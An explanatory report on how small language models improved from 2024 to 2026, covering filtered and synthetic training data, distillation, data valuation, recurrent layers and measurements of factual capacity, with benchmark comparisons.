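A 1.71-billion-parameter model trained on 350 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu scored 37 percent on the MMLU exam questions and 57 percent on ARC, a set of school science questions. The same model trained on 350 billion tokens of FineWeb scored 33 and 46 percent. With FineWeb-Edu, the model reached 33.6 percent on MMLU after 38 billion tokens, while matching that score with the next-best open dataset took about 300 billion.

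People wrote most of this text, so the gain does not come from a model writing imitations of test questions. But the filter favours school subjects, and MMLU and ARC consist of exam questions. FineWeb-Edu has a higher proportion of pages about education and history than FineWeb and a lower proportion about business, entertainment and travel. Models trained on it are better at predicting Wikipedia, academic papers and code, but worse at predicting ordinary web pages and social media. Penedo and colleagues chose the cutoff of 3 partly because stricter filtering lowered scores on other benchmarks, such as HellaSwag, which covers everyday situations.

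Developers can recover some of this breadth by mixing datasets. *SmolLM2* (2025), which describes a family of small open models, compares FineWeb-Edu with DCLM, another filtered web dataset. DCLM's classifier selects text that resembles either answers to instructions or popular posts on a Reddit forum for simple explanations, so the dataset is more conversational than FineWeb-Edu. A model trained on 60 percent FineWeb-Edu and 40 percent DCLM scored nearly as well on MMLU and ARC as one trained on FineWeb-Edu alone.

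### Controlled studies of synthetic text

A model can write training text from its own knowledge, as GPT-3.5 did for phi-1's textbooks, or it can rephrase existing web pages. When rephrasing, the model takes most of the facts from the page and mainly changes how they are presented. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), at Meta and elsewhere, compared the two approaches by training more than 1,000 models, mostly with 100 million to 3 billion parameters. The table summarises the findings they reported in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*.

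| Training text | Result, compared with web text alone |
|---|---|
| Rephrased pages only | No faster |
| One-third rephrased pages, two-thirds web | Reaches the same loss 5 to 10 times faster with large data budgets |
| Textbooks only | Clearly higher loss |
| One-third textbooks, two-thirds web | Better only after about 20 billion tokens |
| Two-thirds textbooks, one-third web | Worse |

The best share was about 30 percent for pages rephrased in a clear, encyclopedic style, but often below 5 percent for textbooks in smaller runs. Most developers would probably see a smaller speed-up, because these experiments used unfiltered web text. Someone starting from a filtered dataset such as FineWeb-Edu would have less to gain.

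In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) started from better text and measured average scores over 12 benchmarks instead of loss. They took FineWeb pages with high educational ratings, had a one-billion-parameter model rewrite them in various formats, and trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on half original and half rewritten text.

| Training text | Average score |
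|---|---|
| Highly rated FineWeb pages only | 11.8 |
| DCLM only | 13.8 |
| Half rewritten in the style of Wikipedia | 13.1 |
| Half rewritten as tutorials | 14.3 |
| Half rewritten as lists of questions and answers | 14.5 |
| Half rewritten as tables with a question | 14.8 |
| Half rewritten as maths problems | 15.3 |

Rewriting a page as a set of problems or a table worked better than paraphrasing it. Models trained only on the rewritten text did worse, and one trained on tutorials alone scored 12.3. In a further experiment, mixtures with 60 to 80 percent synthetic text gave the best results, at least twice the share that Kang and colleagues recommend. The difference may come from what each group measured. Kang and colleagues measured loss on many kinds of writing, which is higher when the training text lacks variety, while benchmarks test for short, correct answers.

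As with phi-1's exercises, it is unclear whether the gains come from better training text or from text that better matches the format of the tests, a distinction Niklaus and colleagues caution readers to keep in mind. The table format added 18.7 points on SQuAD, a reading test with short answers, but lowered scores on HellaSwag. Leaked questions are an unlikely explanation, since the rewritten text overlapped with the benchmarks less often than the original web pages did.

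*Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) describes a smaller experiment that measured loss on unseen web text, so its gains can't come from practising for a test. It used a 300-million-parameter model and only 200 million tokens of real web text. Adding 32 rephrased versions of each document lowered the loss from 3.55 to 3.41 nats, a modest gain that would otherwise have taken 1.48 times as much real text.

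### When synthetic text fails

Repetition in synthetic text, which Eldan and Li had to overcome in 2023, is still a problem. Niklaus and colleagues compared maths problems written by two models with 1.7 billion parameters each. Qwen 3 followed the requested format every time, while only 68 percent of SmolLM2's outputs had complete solutions. Models trained on SmolLM2's text were nevertheless better, apparently because the text was more varied. In a larger sample from Qwen 3, 7,619 of 10,000 outputs began with the same word.

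Developers now accept some wrong answers in return for variety. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of open models trained on about 10 trillion synthetic tokens, most of them never checked for correctness. Its developers combine randomly chosen attributes in each prompt, much as Eldan and Li combined three random words. They argue that strict checking would remove too much of the resulting diversity. Gunasekar and colleagues had also noticed many errors in the GPT-3.5 text used to train phi-1, but the model still learned to program.

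Synthetic text generated with careless prompts brings little benefit. In *BeyondWeb* (2025), DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation, reports tests of a billion-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens. Training twice on the same 10 billion tokens of good web text gave an average accuracy of 45.5 percent. Replacing the second pass with a model's continuations of the documents gave 46.2 percent, the same as training on 20 billion tokens of unrepeated real text. DatologyAI's own mixture of rewriting methods reached 50.4 percent, though the company has a commercial interest in that result. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) reports a similar difference for 400-million-parameter models. Its measure of how far synthetic text makes up for a shortage of real text fell from 79 to 39 percent when the generator was not specially trained for the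 task.

Some theorists had predicted that models trained on other models' output would lose the variety of human writing and get worse, a failure called model collapse. Kang and colleagues saw no sign of it with rephrased pages, but their results with generated textbook-style text did fit the prediction, especially in small runs. They tested only one generation of training, so the results don't show what happens when each new model learns from the previous one's output.

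Synthetic text may help small models more than large ones. Kang and colleagues found that the advantage of adding textbooks seemed to shrink as models grew. K2-Horizon's developers found that mathematical and instruction-style data helped small models quickly but then stopped helping, while larger models kept gaining from web text.

### Do small models still depend on large ones?

Large models wrote, selected or graded the text in most of this work, so whether small models improved independently depends on what the large model did.

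TinyStories depended on large models the most, because they wrote every story. GPT-3.5 also wrote the synthetic textbooks and exercises used to train phi-1. Training phi-1 took about 4 × 10^20 FLOP, by the usual estimate, and training GPT-3, the predecessor of GPT-3.5, took nearly 800 times as much. The figures for phi-1's own training, 7 billion tokens and four days, therefore exclude much of the computation that made it possible. But GPT-3.5 already existed and served many other purposes, so Microsoft's only extra cost was generating the text.

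Rating pages requires much less from a large model. Gunasekar and colleagues saw their use of GPT-4 for this merely as a way to avoid tedious human annotation. Large models rated about 100,000 samples for phi-1 and 460,000 pages for FineWeb-Edu, so a well-funded group could have hired people to rate them instead. GPT-2's developers had already used Reddit users' votes to choose pages in 2019.

Rephrasing also turns out not to need a very large model. Kang and colleagues got better text from an 8-billion-parameter model than from one with 3 billion, but using 70 billion parameters brought no further improvement and sometimes made the text worse. DatologyAI saw little gain beyond 3 billion. Niklaus and colleagues put the limit at about one billion for most prompts. When they trained a 500-million-parameter student, text from generators of different sizes gave these scores:

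| Generator | Student's average score |
|---|---|
| 270M | 11.0 |
| 1B | 12.1 |
| 4B | 11.5 |
| 12B | 11.5 |
| 27B | 11.5 |

The differences among the four larger generators are not much bigger than the variation between repeated runs. Even models below a billion parameters can generate useful training text. A 1.2-billion-parameter student scored 11.8 when trained on highly rated web pages alone. When half its training text was tutorials generated by SmolLM2, it scored 14.5 with the 360-million-parameter version and 12.7 with the 135-million-parameter version. The students were larger than the models that generated the tutorials, so the gains can't have come simply from copying a stronger teacher.

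Generating synthetic text with smaller models also takes much less compute. Niklaus and colleagues used the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2 to write a dataset of 486 billion tokens in about 14,700 GPU-hours. An earlier dataset of 400 billion tokens, written by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, took about 352,000 GPU-hours.

Small models can now do much of the rewriting themselves, but large models are still involved at an earlier stage. SmolLM2 trained partly on FineWeb-Edu, which Llama 3 70B had helped to select, and the source pages in most of these experiments came through the same filter. A generator may also add facts from its own training that are missing from the page, as DatologyAI acknowledges about its continuation experiment.

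## 2024 to 2026: new model families under a billion parameters

In 2022 Google trained PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, on 780 billion tokens. By 2025, companies were training models a thousandth of PaLM's size on several trillion tokens. These models combine text filtering like that used for phi and FineWeb-Edu with very long training, and many also learn from a larger model. The best ones solve more school mathematics problems than PaLM did.

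The table covers three families: Meta's MobileLLM-R1, Alibaba's Qwen3, and Olmicro, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). The figures for MobileLLM-R1 and Qwen3 come from *MobileLLM-R1* (Zhao, Chang and colleagues, 2025), and those for Olmicro from *Olmicro* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum that summarizes Ai2's technical report. The token counts leave out fine-tuning.

| Model | Released | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training text | Larger model as teacher |
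|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileLLM-R1 140M | September 2025 | 4.2 trillion | 30,000 | Open datasets, resampled | Yes |
| MobileLLM-R1 360M | September 2025 | 4.2 trillion | 11,700 | Open datasets, resampled | Yes |
| MobileLLM-R1 950M | September 2025 | 4.2 trillion | 4,400 | Open datasets, resampled | Yes |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 2025 | 36 trillion | 60,000 | Proprietary | Yes |
| Olmicro 275M | November 2026 | 0.62 trillion | 2,300 | Open datasets | No |
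| Olmicro 450M | November 2026 | 0.95 trillion | 2,100 | Open datasets | No |
| Olmicro 810M | November 2026 | 1.62 trillion | 2,000 | Open datasets | No |

The Chinchilla rule is to train on 20 tokens per parameter. Olmicro's ratio is about 100 times as high, and Qwen3-0.6B's is 3,000 times as high. Their developers used more training compute to get better models that still need little compute to run.

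In 2020, OpenAI trained the smallest GPT-3 on 2,400 tokens per parameter, slightly more than Ai2 used for Olmicro 275M. That GPT-3 model was still poor at nearly everything, so long training alone can't explain why small models improved.

### Where the parameters go

Meta's earlier MobileLLM family, from 2024, was designed for phones. It used many narrow layers instead of a few wide ones, and a single embedding table for both reading tokens and predicting them. MobileLLM-R1 keeps the shared table. With a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, the table takes up much of a small model:

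| Model | Layers | Width | Embedding table | Share of all parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileLLM-R1 140M | 15 | 576 | 74M | 53% |
| MobileLLM-R1 360M | 15 | 1,024 | 131M | 37% |
| MobileLLM-R1 950M | 22 | 1,536 | 197M | 21% |

A separate output table would add 74 million parameters to the smallest model without adding any layers. A smaller vocabulary would also save parameters, but Meta used the Llama 3.2 tokenizer. This helps with distillation, because a student model can copy a teacher's probabilities token by token only if the two share a vocabulary.

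A layer's parameter count grows with the square of its width, so halving the width allows four times as many layers for the same total. In the TinyStories experiments, extra depth helped models keep track of a story, while extra width helped them store facts. But extra layers slow a model down, because it must run them one after another. According to *Olmicro*, Ai2's researchers widened part of each layer to eight times the model's width rather than adding layers, because extra depth slows a small model more than widening does, both in training and in use.

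### How Meta's researchers valued their data

Zhao and colleagues assumed that poor text harms a small model more than a large one, because a small model has little capacity to spare. They had about 1.8 trillion tokens of open data from 14 sources and had to decide how much of each to use. Training a full model on every mixture would have taken far too much compute, so they estimated the value of each source in stages.

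They first built small sets of good examples to measure progress. They took documents with high scores from the FineWeb-Edu classifier, asked a language model whether each one belonged in a collection for testing reasoning, and kept the top 10 percent. Removing near-duplicates left about 10,000 examples per source, which they combined into probe sets for code, mathematics and general knowledge.

They then trained models with one source missing at a time and measured the loss on each probe set. They drew equally from every source so that differences in size would not skew the comparison. Leaving out FineWeb-Edu raised the loss most in all three areas, including code and mathematics. StarCoder, a collection of computer code, helped mathematics more than OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, helped code. Researchers had commonly assumed that mathematical data helped code more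 than code helped mathematics.

To set the proportions, they estimated the influence of individual examples. Training on an example x shifts the model's parameters in a direction given by the gradient of its loss. If that shift also lowers the loss on a probe example, x is useful. The estimate is

influence of x ≈ ∇L(probe) · H⁻¹ · ∇L(x)

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss and H describes how the loss curves around the model's current parameters. The paper prints the formula with a minus sign, which would make useful examples negative, but the procedure treats positive scores as useful. Computing H exactly is impractical for a language model, so Zhao and colleagues used an approximation. They trained separate models on code, mathematics and knowledge, scored examples at ten points in each model's training, and gave the later points more weight. A source's average score, adjusted for the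 length of its documents, determined its share of the training text.

Pretraining had two phases of 2 trillion tokens each. The last column of the next table shows the number of tokens drawn from each source divided by the number of tokens in that source.

| Source | Size (billions of tokens) | Share of phase 1 | Share of phase 2 | Passes in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1,300 | 63.8% | 54.8% | 1.8 |
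| StarCoder | 264 | 10.7% | 0.5% | 0.85 |
| FineMath | 34 | – | 8.0% | 4.7 |
| OpenWebMath | 12.6 | 6.9% | 23.3% | 48 |
| Wikipedia | 3.7 | 5.0% | 0.1% | 28 |
| Facebook Natural Reasoning | 1.8 | – | 3.2% | 35 |

The model trained on 4.2 trillion tokens drawn from a pool of about 2 trillion, with some sources repeated far more than others. It went through the web text less than twice and OpenWebMath about 48 times. This mixture gave better predictions than equal sampling on tests of code, mathematics and general reasoning, but that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of so many repeats.

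The next stage, mid-training, was shorter and used more specialised text, in two phases of 100 billion tokens. The researchers used the model itself to score each example's influence. They discarded examples with zero or negative influence, recalculated the proportions, trained the model, and scored everything again. They stopped after two rounds because most examples no longer had a positive influence.

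A model's benchmark score after pretraining can be a poor guide to its score after mid-training. In a side experiment, Zhao and colleagues pretrained models on about a trillion tokens at four learning rates. All four scored between 26.9 and 27.9 percent on MMLU, just above chance. After identical mid-training, the model pretrained at the lowest learning rate scored 27.6 percent, while the one pretrained at the highest scored 36.3 percent.

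The valuation took about 6,800 GPU-hours, compared with the roughly 38,000 that Zhao and colleagues report for pretraining and mid-training.

### Learning from a teacher

During mid-training, MobileLLM-R1 learned from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model more than eight times the size of the largest student. Zhao and colleagues trained the student to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Its usual form for distillation is

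KL = Σ p(v) × ln(p(v) / q(v))

where p(v) is the teacher's probability for token v, q(v) is the student's, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. It is zero only when the two agree on every token.

Suppose a text reads "She put the kettle on the". The teacher gives "stove" 50 percent and "hob" 30 percent, the student gives them 70 and 10 percent, and their probabilities for every other word are the same. The divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.7) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.1), or 0.16 nats. If the next word in the text is "stove", ordinary training would raise the student's 70 percent further, while distillation lowers it towards 50 and raises "hob" towards 30.

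A teacher can also write answers for the student to train on. This takes less computation because the teacher generates its text only once, and the two models don't need the same tokenizer. MobileLLM-R1's final training used this approach. Zhao and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on 866,000 examples of following instructions, then on 6.2 million worked solutions in mathematics, science and programming. They trained on the full set of solutions four times, allowing up to 32,000 tokens per solution. Larger models had written these solutions, and their tokens are not included in the 4.2 trillion.

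The alternative to imitation is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training rewards the attempts that succeed. After Zhao and colleagues trained the 950-million-parameter base model this way for 100 steps, it solved 57.0 percent of the school word problems in GSM8K. The paper gives two conflicting figures, 67.5 and 74.0 percent, for the version trained on larger models' solutions. Adding reinforcement learning after imitation brought no significant improvement. But 100 steps is a short run, so these results are better evidence of which method needs less compute than of how far reinforcement learning could improve a small model.

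Distillation makes it harder to isolate the effect of model size. *Olmicro* points out that Google and Meta distilled the small Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 models from larger teachers, so differences between sizes partly reflect the teacher. Ai2 trained Olmicro's base models without a teacher, so they are better evidence of what a small network can learn from text.

### Does reasoning need a large model or a vast corpus?

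In 2022, the evidence suggested that step-by-step reasoning required about 100 billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that Qwen3-0.6B had already refuted this. They wanted to test a second belief, that a small model needs an enormous corpus, such as Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens, to learn to reason.

The table shows the two models' scores, in percent, before and after their final training. MATH500 has 500 math problems from high-school to competition level, AIME is a difficult American school math competition, and LiveCodeBench consists of programming problems.

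| Stage | Test | MobileLLM-R1 950M | Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | MMLU | 47.4 | 52.4 |
| | GSM8K | 61.6 | 60.9 |
| | MATH500 | 26.8 | 29.8 |
| | HumanEval | 46.3 | 30.5 |
| Final model | GSM8K | 67.5 | 79.2 |
| | MATH500 | 74.0 | 73.0 |
| | AIME 2024 | 15.5 | 11.3 |
| | AIME 2025 | 16.3 | 17.0 |
| | LiveCodeBench | 19.9 | 14.9 |

Both base models beat the 56.9 percent that the 540-billion-parameter PaLM scored on GSM8K with chain-of-thought prompts, and both beat GPT-3's 43.9 percent on MMLU. Some of this advantage comes from training on similar material. Zhao and colleagues describe their method as free of benchmark data, yet the last phase of mid-training included the official training questions for GSM8K and seven other tests. Those questions made up about 1 percent of the phase, or a billion tokens, but came from a listed total of around 10,000 examples, so training repeated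 each one many times. Using them isn't cheating, since they are separate from the test questions, but PaLM had no comparable preparation. Even so, a model with fewer than a billion parameters can clearly work through school problems.

The evidence about corpus size is weaker than it looks, because MobileLLM-R1 950M, which used 11.7 percent of Qwen3's tokens, is also 59 percent larger than Qwen3-0.6B. Estimated as six times parameters times tokens, its training compute was 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP, between a fifth and a sixth of that used for Qwen3-0.6B. Both versions of the Chinchilla loss formula predict that, on the same kind of text, a model of MobileLLM-R1's size trained on 4.2 trillion tokens will have a slightly lower loss than one of Qwen3-0.6B's size trained on 36 trillion, by 0.01 nats in the published fit and 0.04 in the corrected one. These ratios of tokens to parameters are far outside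 the range of the original experiments, but the calculation suggests that the extra parameters could make up for the smaller number of tokens without any special data.

"Less data" is also relative, since the model trained on 14 times as many tokens as GPT-3, and its main source, FineWeb-Edu, was selected from a much larger dataset.

A better test of the data is to compare models that received the same final training. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned several open models on the same reasoning examples, going through them once:

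| Model | MATH | GSM8K | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 135M | 3.2 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| MobileLLM-R1 140M | 4.8 | 3.7 | 1.1 |
| SmolLM2 360M | 5.2 | 7.4 | 3.4 |
| MobileLLM-R1 360M | 19.2 | 23.8 | 4.0 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 41.4 | 50.5 | 7.4 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 53.0 | 58.8 | 11.4 |
| MobileLLM-R1 950M | 57.8 | 68.5 | 13.7 |

The earlier training made a large difference at 360 million parameters, where MobileLLM-R1 scored more than three times as high as SmolLM2 on both mathematics tests. It mattered much less near a billion parameters. The paper's abstract compares MobileLLM-R1's 15.5 percent on AIME with 0.6 percent for OLMo 2, Ai2's earlier open model, but OLMo 2 had not trained on these reasoning examples. After training on them, OLMo 2 came within 5 points of MobileLLM-R1 on MATH. OLMo 2 has about 50 percent more parameters, so Meta's data still explains some of MobileLLM-R1's performance,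 but most of the lead in the abstract came from the worked solutions written by larger models.

Size also affects how much a model gains from those solutions. The next table gives scores before and after the final training.

| Model | GSM8K before | GSM8K after | MATH500 before | MATH500 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileLLM-R1 140M | 16.3 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 6.2 |
| MobileLLM-R1 360M | 39.4 | 24.5 | 13.4 | 28.4 |
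| MobileLLM-R1 950M | 61.6 | 67.5 | 26.8 | 74.0 |

The comparison isn't exact, because the base models had worked examples in the prompt and the final models did not. But the pattern resembles the 2022 results, in which chains of thought hurt small models and helped large ones. A longer solution gives a model more chances to make a mistake that spoils the later steps, so a 140-million-parameter model may do better with a short answer, though a model that makes few mistakes per step still gains from writing out its work. The size at which long reasoning helps has fallen from tens of billions of parameters to the hundreds of millions, at least for models trained specifically to do it.

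Small models also have less room for several skills at once. In one set of experiments, the 950-million-parameter model scored 60.0 percent on MATH but only 0.6 percent on LiveCodeBench after fine-tuning on mathematics and science. Adding programming data raised LiveCodeBench to 13.7 percent and lowered MATH to 57.8 percent. The MMLU score ranged from 39.9 percent with programming alone to 45.6 percent with science alone. Pretraining involved a similar trade-off. The 360-million-parameter MobileLLM-R1 averaged 51.0 percent on eight common-sense tests, below the 56.6 percent of SmolLM2, a model of similar size that it had beaten at mathematics.

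### Recurrent layers and the memory needed for long texts

Long reasoning also strains the memory of small devices. An attention layer stores a set of numbers for every token it has read, known as the key-value cache, and uses them to process later tokens. Based on its published dimensions, MobileLLM-R1 950M needs about 1.1 GB for this cache at 32,768 tokens, with two bytes per number. That is more than twice the memory its parameters need when compressed to 4 bits each. On a Samsung Galaxy S22 phone, the model generated about 25 tokens per second after 8,000 tokens of context and ran out of memory at 16,000. The 140-million-parameter version still generated 80 tokens per second at 32,000.

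Olmicro reduces the problem by replacing four out of every five attention layers with Gated DeltaNet layers. A Gated DeltaNet layer is recurrent, which means that it reads the tokens in order and keeps a fixed-size summary instead of a growing cache. The summary is a table of numbers, S, that works like a small rewritable memory. For each token, the layer computes a key k, which is an address, and a value v to store there, and then updates the table:

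S ← α × (S − β × (S k) kᵀ) + β × v kᵀ

S k is what the table currently holds at address k. The layer removes a fraction β of it and adds the same fraction of the new value, while α, between 0 and 1, lets older contents fade. The layer reads from the table by multiplying S by a query. The table stays the same size however long the text is, so the layer must overwrite old information to make room for new. The remaining attention layers can still look up exact words from far back in the text.

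For Olmicro 2.7B, this reduces the memory needed at 64,000 tokens from 7.50 to 1.55 GiB, according to oaoage's *Ai2 の Olmicro* (2026), a Japanese news summary. Both numbers are Ai2's calculations, not measurements. The smallest Olmicro still needs about 520 MiB at that length, roughly as much as its parameters take up at two bytes each.

Recurrent layers also make positional encodings unnecessary. Attention alone does not capture the order of tokens, so most models add a signal for position, which developers often have to rescale to extend a model to longer texts. Olmicro's recurrent layers supply the order instead, so Ai2 could extend the context to 64,000 tokens without changing the network.

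Qwen 3.5, the 2026 successor to Qwen3, uses a similar design, with three Gated DeltaNet layers for each attention layer (*ArchSpace*, 2026). Gated DeltaNet layers add many parameters to a small model. In experiments with 135-million-parameter models, *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) lists 1.78 million parameters for a Gated DeltaNet block and 0.88 million for the attention block it replaces.

Ai2 (2026) reports that Olmo Hybrid, an earlier model that mixes attention and recurrent layers, beat its all-attention predecessor Olmo 3 in every main area after mid-training. But the smallest Olmo 3 model has 7 billion parameters, and Ai2 predicts from its scaling analysis that larger hybrids save more training tokens, so the saving may be modest for a 275-million-parameter model. Lower memory use is the stronger reason to use recurrent layers in a small model.

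### Olmicro and the effect of size

Ai2 built Olmicro to help researchers study how abilities develop during training. Many had used EleutherAI's Pythia models for this since 2023, but even the largest, with 12 billion parameters, scores at chance on MMLU and below 5 percent on GSM8K. The Pythia models therefore reveal little about how a model acquires the abilities these benchmarks test.

All five Olmicro models went through the same three training stages. Pretraining used 2,000 tokens for each parameter outside the embeddings. Mid-training added 100 billion curated tokens, and a final stage on long texts added another 100 billion. The training times below assume that the GPUs run at half their maximum speed.

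| Model | Pretraining tokens | Layers (recurrent + attention) | Estimated days on one 8-GPU machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 275M | 423 billion | 8 + 2 | 1.0 |
| 450M | 754 billion | 12 + 3 | 2.8 |
| 810M | 1.42 trillion | 12 + 3 | 8.8 |
| 1.4B | 2.59 trillion | 16 + 4 | 28 |
| 2.7B | 5.07 trillion | 24 + 6 | 103 |

Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* reports that pretraining the smallest model takes about a day on eight NVIDIA B300 GPUs. The full run used about 10^21 FLOP, estimated as six FLOP per parameter per training token. This is 12 times OpenAI's estimate for GPT-1, which took a month to train.

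Ai2 tested the models on OlmoBaseEval, which averages five groups of tasks: multiple-choice science and mathematics questions, other multiple-choice questions, questions with written answers, mathematics, and code. The average rises from 27.4 at 275 million parameters to 56.5 at 2.7 billion, or about 9 points each time the size doubles. A line fitted to the four smaller models predicted the largest one's score to within 0.3 points.

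This average shows no jump anywhere in the range. The smallest model, with 275 million parameters, already answers multiple-choice questions well above chance and solves some mathematics and coding problems. Reinforcement learning applied directly to the base models more than doubled their MATH-500 scores at every size, according to Local Model Watch's *Ai2、小型ハイブリッドモデル群Olmicroをオープン公開* (2026), a Japanese summary of Ai2's results. The training took only 400 steps, and for models up to 1.4 billion parameters it took under seven hours on one machine. Because the training depends on rewarding successful attempts, even the smallest base model must already have been able to solve some problems.

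An average over five groups of tasks can still hide a sudden change in one of them. The curve also doesn't isolate the effect of size. The largest model was trained on more than eight times as many tokens as the smallest and used about 100 times as much compute, so the 29-point gain reflects both more parameters and more training data. The later training stages were also the same length for every model, so they make up about a third of the smallest model's training but only 4 percent of the largest's.

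Ai2 released 1,707 intermediate copies of the models, so researchers can separate the effect of model size from the effect of the amount of training data themselves. For example, they could compare the 275M and 2.7B models after each had been trained on 400 billion tokens. But Ai2 lowers the learning rate to zero by the end of each stage, so a copy from the middle of a long run will perform worse than a finished model trained on the same number of tokens. The 2020 scaling laws had the same problem.

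Other models provide more evidence that size doesn't settle which abilities appear. Below are MMLU scores from Zhao and colleagues for models between 268 million and 1.24 billion parameters:

| Base model | Parameters | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 268M | 26.5 |
| MobileLLM-R1 360M | 359M | 26.8 |
| SmolLM2 360M | 362M | 24.7 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 494M | 47.5 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 596M | 52.4 |
| MobileLLM-R1 950M | 949M | 47.4 |
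| Gemma 3 1B | 1.00B | 26.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.24B | 32.0 |

Parameter count alone doesn't determine the score. In the first five rows, the ability appears at about half a billion parameters, but Gemma 3 1B has twice as many and still scores close to chance. Du and colleagues' models, which had up to 6 billion, also scored close to chance. A model with 500 million parameters can score well on this test if it is trained on enough of the right text. No model in the table with fewer than 400 million scores well.

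Olmicro 2.7B roughly matched Hugging Face's SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on more than twice as many tokens. In Ai2's comparison of models trained without a teacher model, only Falcon-H1 scored higher at a similar compute budget. Olmicro trails some models trained more heavily on mathematics and code, at least before further training. Reinforcement learning raised the 2.7B model from 37.4 to 77.3 percent on MATH-500 and from 1.5 to 14.5 percent on AIME 2026. Fine-tuning on worked solutions brought it to 35 percent on AIME, again doing better than reinforcement learning on hard problems.

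### What they still get wrong

Comparing models within one family shows the remaining gap most directly. In *Mimir*, Schneider-Kamp, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen 3.5 models of several sizes under the same conditions. The larger model compared here has 9 billion parameters, a sixtieth of PaLM's size.

| Test | Qwen 3.5 0.8B | Qwen 3.5 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ) | 69.8 | 89.3 |
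| Which of two things a sentence refers to (Winogrande) | 48.9 | 75.1 |
| Most sensible ending (HellaSwag) | 37.0 | 88.6 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 51.5 | 79.5 |
| Harder school science (ARC-Challenge) | 68.4 | 94.1 |
| Reading with counting and arithmetic (DROP) | 45.2 | 82.1 |
| Summaries of government reports, by word overlap | 32.5 | 30.7 |

The small model scores no better than chance on Winogrande, which requires a little common sense about an everyday situation. It scores barely half as high as the larger model on DROP, where the passage contains all the necessary facts, so a lack of knowledge doesn't fully explain the gap. Its summaries score about as well as the larger model's, although counting shared words is a crude way to judge them.

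The HellaSwag score looks oddly low next to the 51.3 that a GPT-3 model of about the same size scored in 2020. The test format probably explains much of the difference. OpenAI compared the probabilities GPT-3 assigned to each ending, while Schneider-Kamp and colleagues had the models write their answers. A small model may rank the right ending first and still fail to state its choice when asked. The written format can therefore understate how well a model picks endings, but failing to state an answer is also a real weakness in a model meant for conversation.

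The gap is even wider in programming, where Qwen 3.5 0.8B solved 30.5 percent of the HumanEval problems and the 4-billion-parameter version solved 78.0 percent. The Qwen3-0.6B base model had also scored 30.5 a year earlier, but in a different evaluation, so the two results are not a reliable measure of progress.

Even doubling a model's size can greatly improve scores on the hardest reasoning tests. Qwen3-1.7B solved 47.0 percent of the AIME 2024 problems, while MobileLLM-R1 950M solved 15.5 percent and Qwen3-0.6B solved 11.3 percent. Zhao and colleagues could not get reliable AIME scores for models below 400 million parameters. On LiveCodeBench, MobileLLM-R1 360M solved 5.1 percent of the problems and the 140-million-parameter version solved 1.7 percent.

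Some of these gaps may shrink with better training. Mimir, with 1.78 billion parameters, averaged 77.8 percent on the seven tests in the table, slightly above Qwen 3.5 9B's 77.1. It applies the same layers to a text several times, so it does more computation per parameter, and it was trained from the start on instructions and worked answers instead of ordinary web pages. But 17 percent of its original training mixture came from a collection built largely out of existing benchmarks and multiple-choice tasks, so its training included an unusual amount of material similar to these tests. On MMLU, the broadest test of knowledge in the table, it scored 67.4 percent, 12 points below Qwen 3.5 9B.

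## How much knowledge fits in a small model

Better training has improved small models' mathematics much more than their memory for facts. A model can use a general method to multiply two numbers it has never seen together, but it can't work out the year a particular bridge opened, so it has to store that year in its parameters. Storage is limited, and several groups have tried to measure the limit.

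### Counting facts in bits

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on biographies of invented people so that they could calculate exactly how much there was to learn. They gave each person a gender, birth date, birth city, university, degree subject and employer, all picked at random from fixed lists. One bit is enough to choose between two equally likely options, so specifying one of the about 2.1 × 10^14 possible combinations takes log₂(2.1 × 10^14), or 47.6 bits.

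To find out how much a trained model had stored, they added up its loss on the facts, ignoring the wording around them:

bits per parameter = (bits in the facts − bits of uncertainty left after training) / N

A birth month, for example, has 12 possible values, so it holds 3.6 bits of information. If the model gives the right month a probability of one half, 1 bit of uncertainty is left, so the model has stored 2.6 bits. The total also includes a few bits per person for learning which of 160 million possible names were in the set.

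Models with a slightly modernised GPT-2 design and 1 to 500 million parameters stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact from a set of biographies appeared 1,000 times in training. None stored more than 2.3, and depth and width made little difference. When each fact appeared only 100 times, they stored about 1 bit per parameter. Varying the wording of each biography worked slightly better than repeating the same text 1,000 times, because the models used less capacity to memorise sentences. After fine-tuning, the models could also answer questions about the people described, so they had learned more than the text itself.

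In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured memorisation by training models on sequences of 64 tokens, each chosen at random from 2,048 possibilities. Each token carries 11 bits, so a sequence carries 704. If someone could use a trained model's predictions to compress a sequence to 204 bits, the model has memorised the other 500. As the dataset grew, the total memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Training at 32-bit instead of 16-bit precision raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra precision did not add to what the models memorised.

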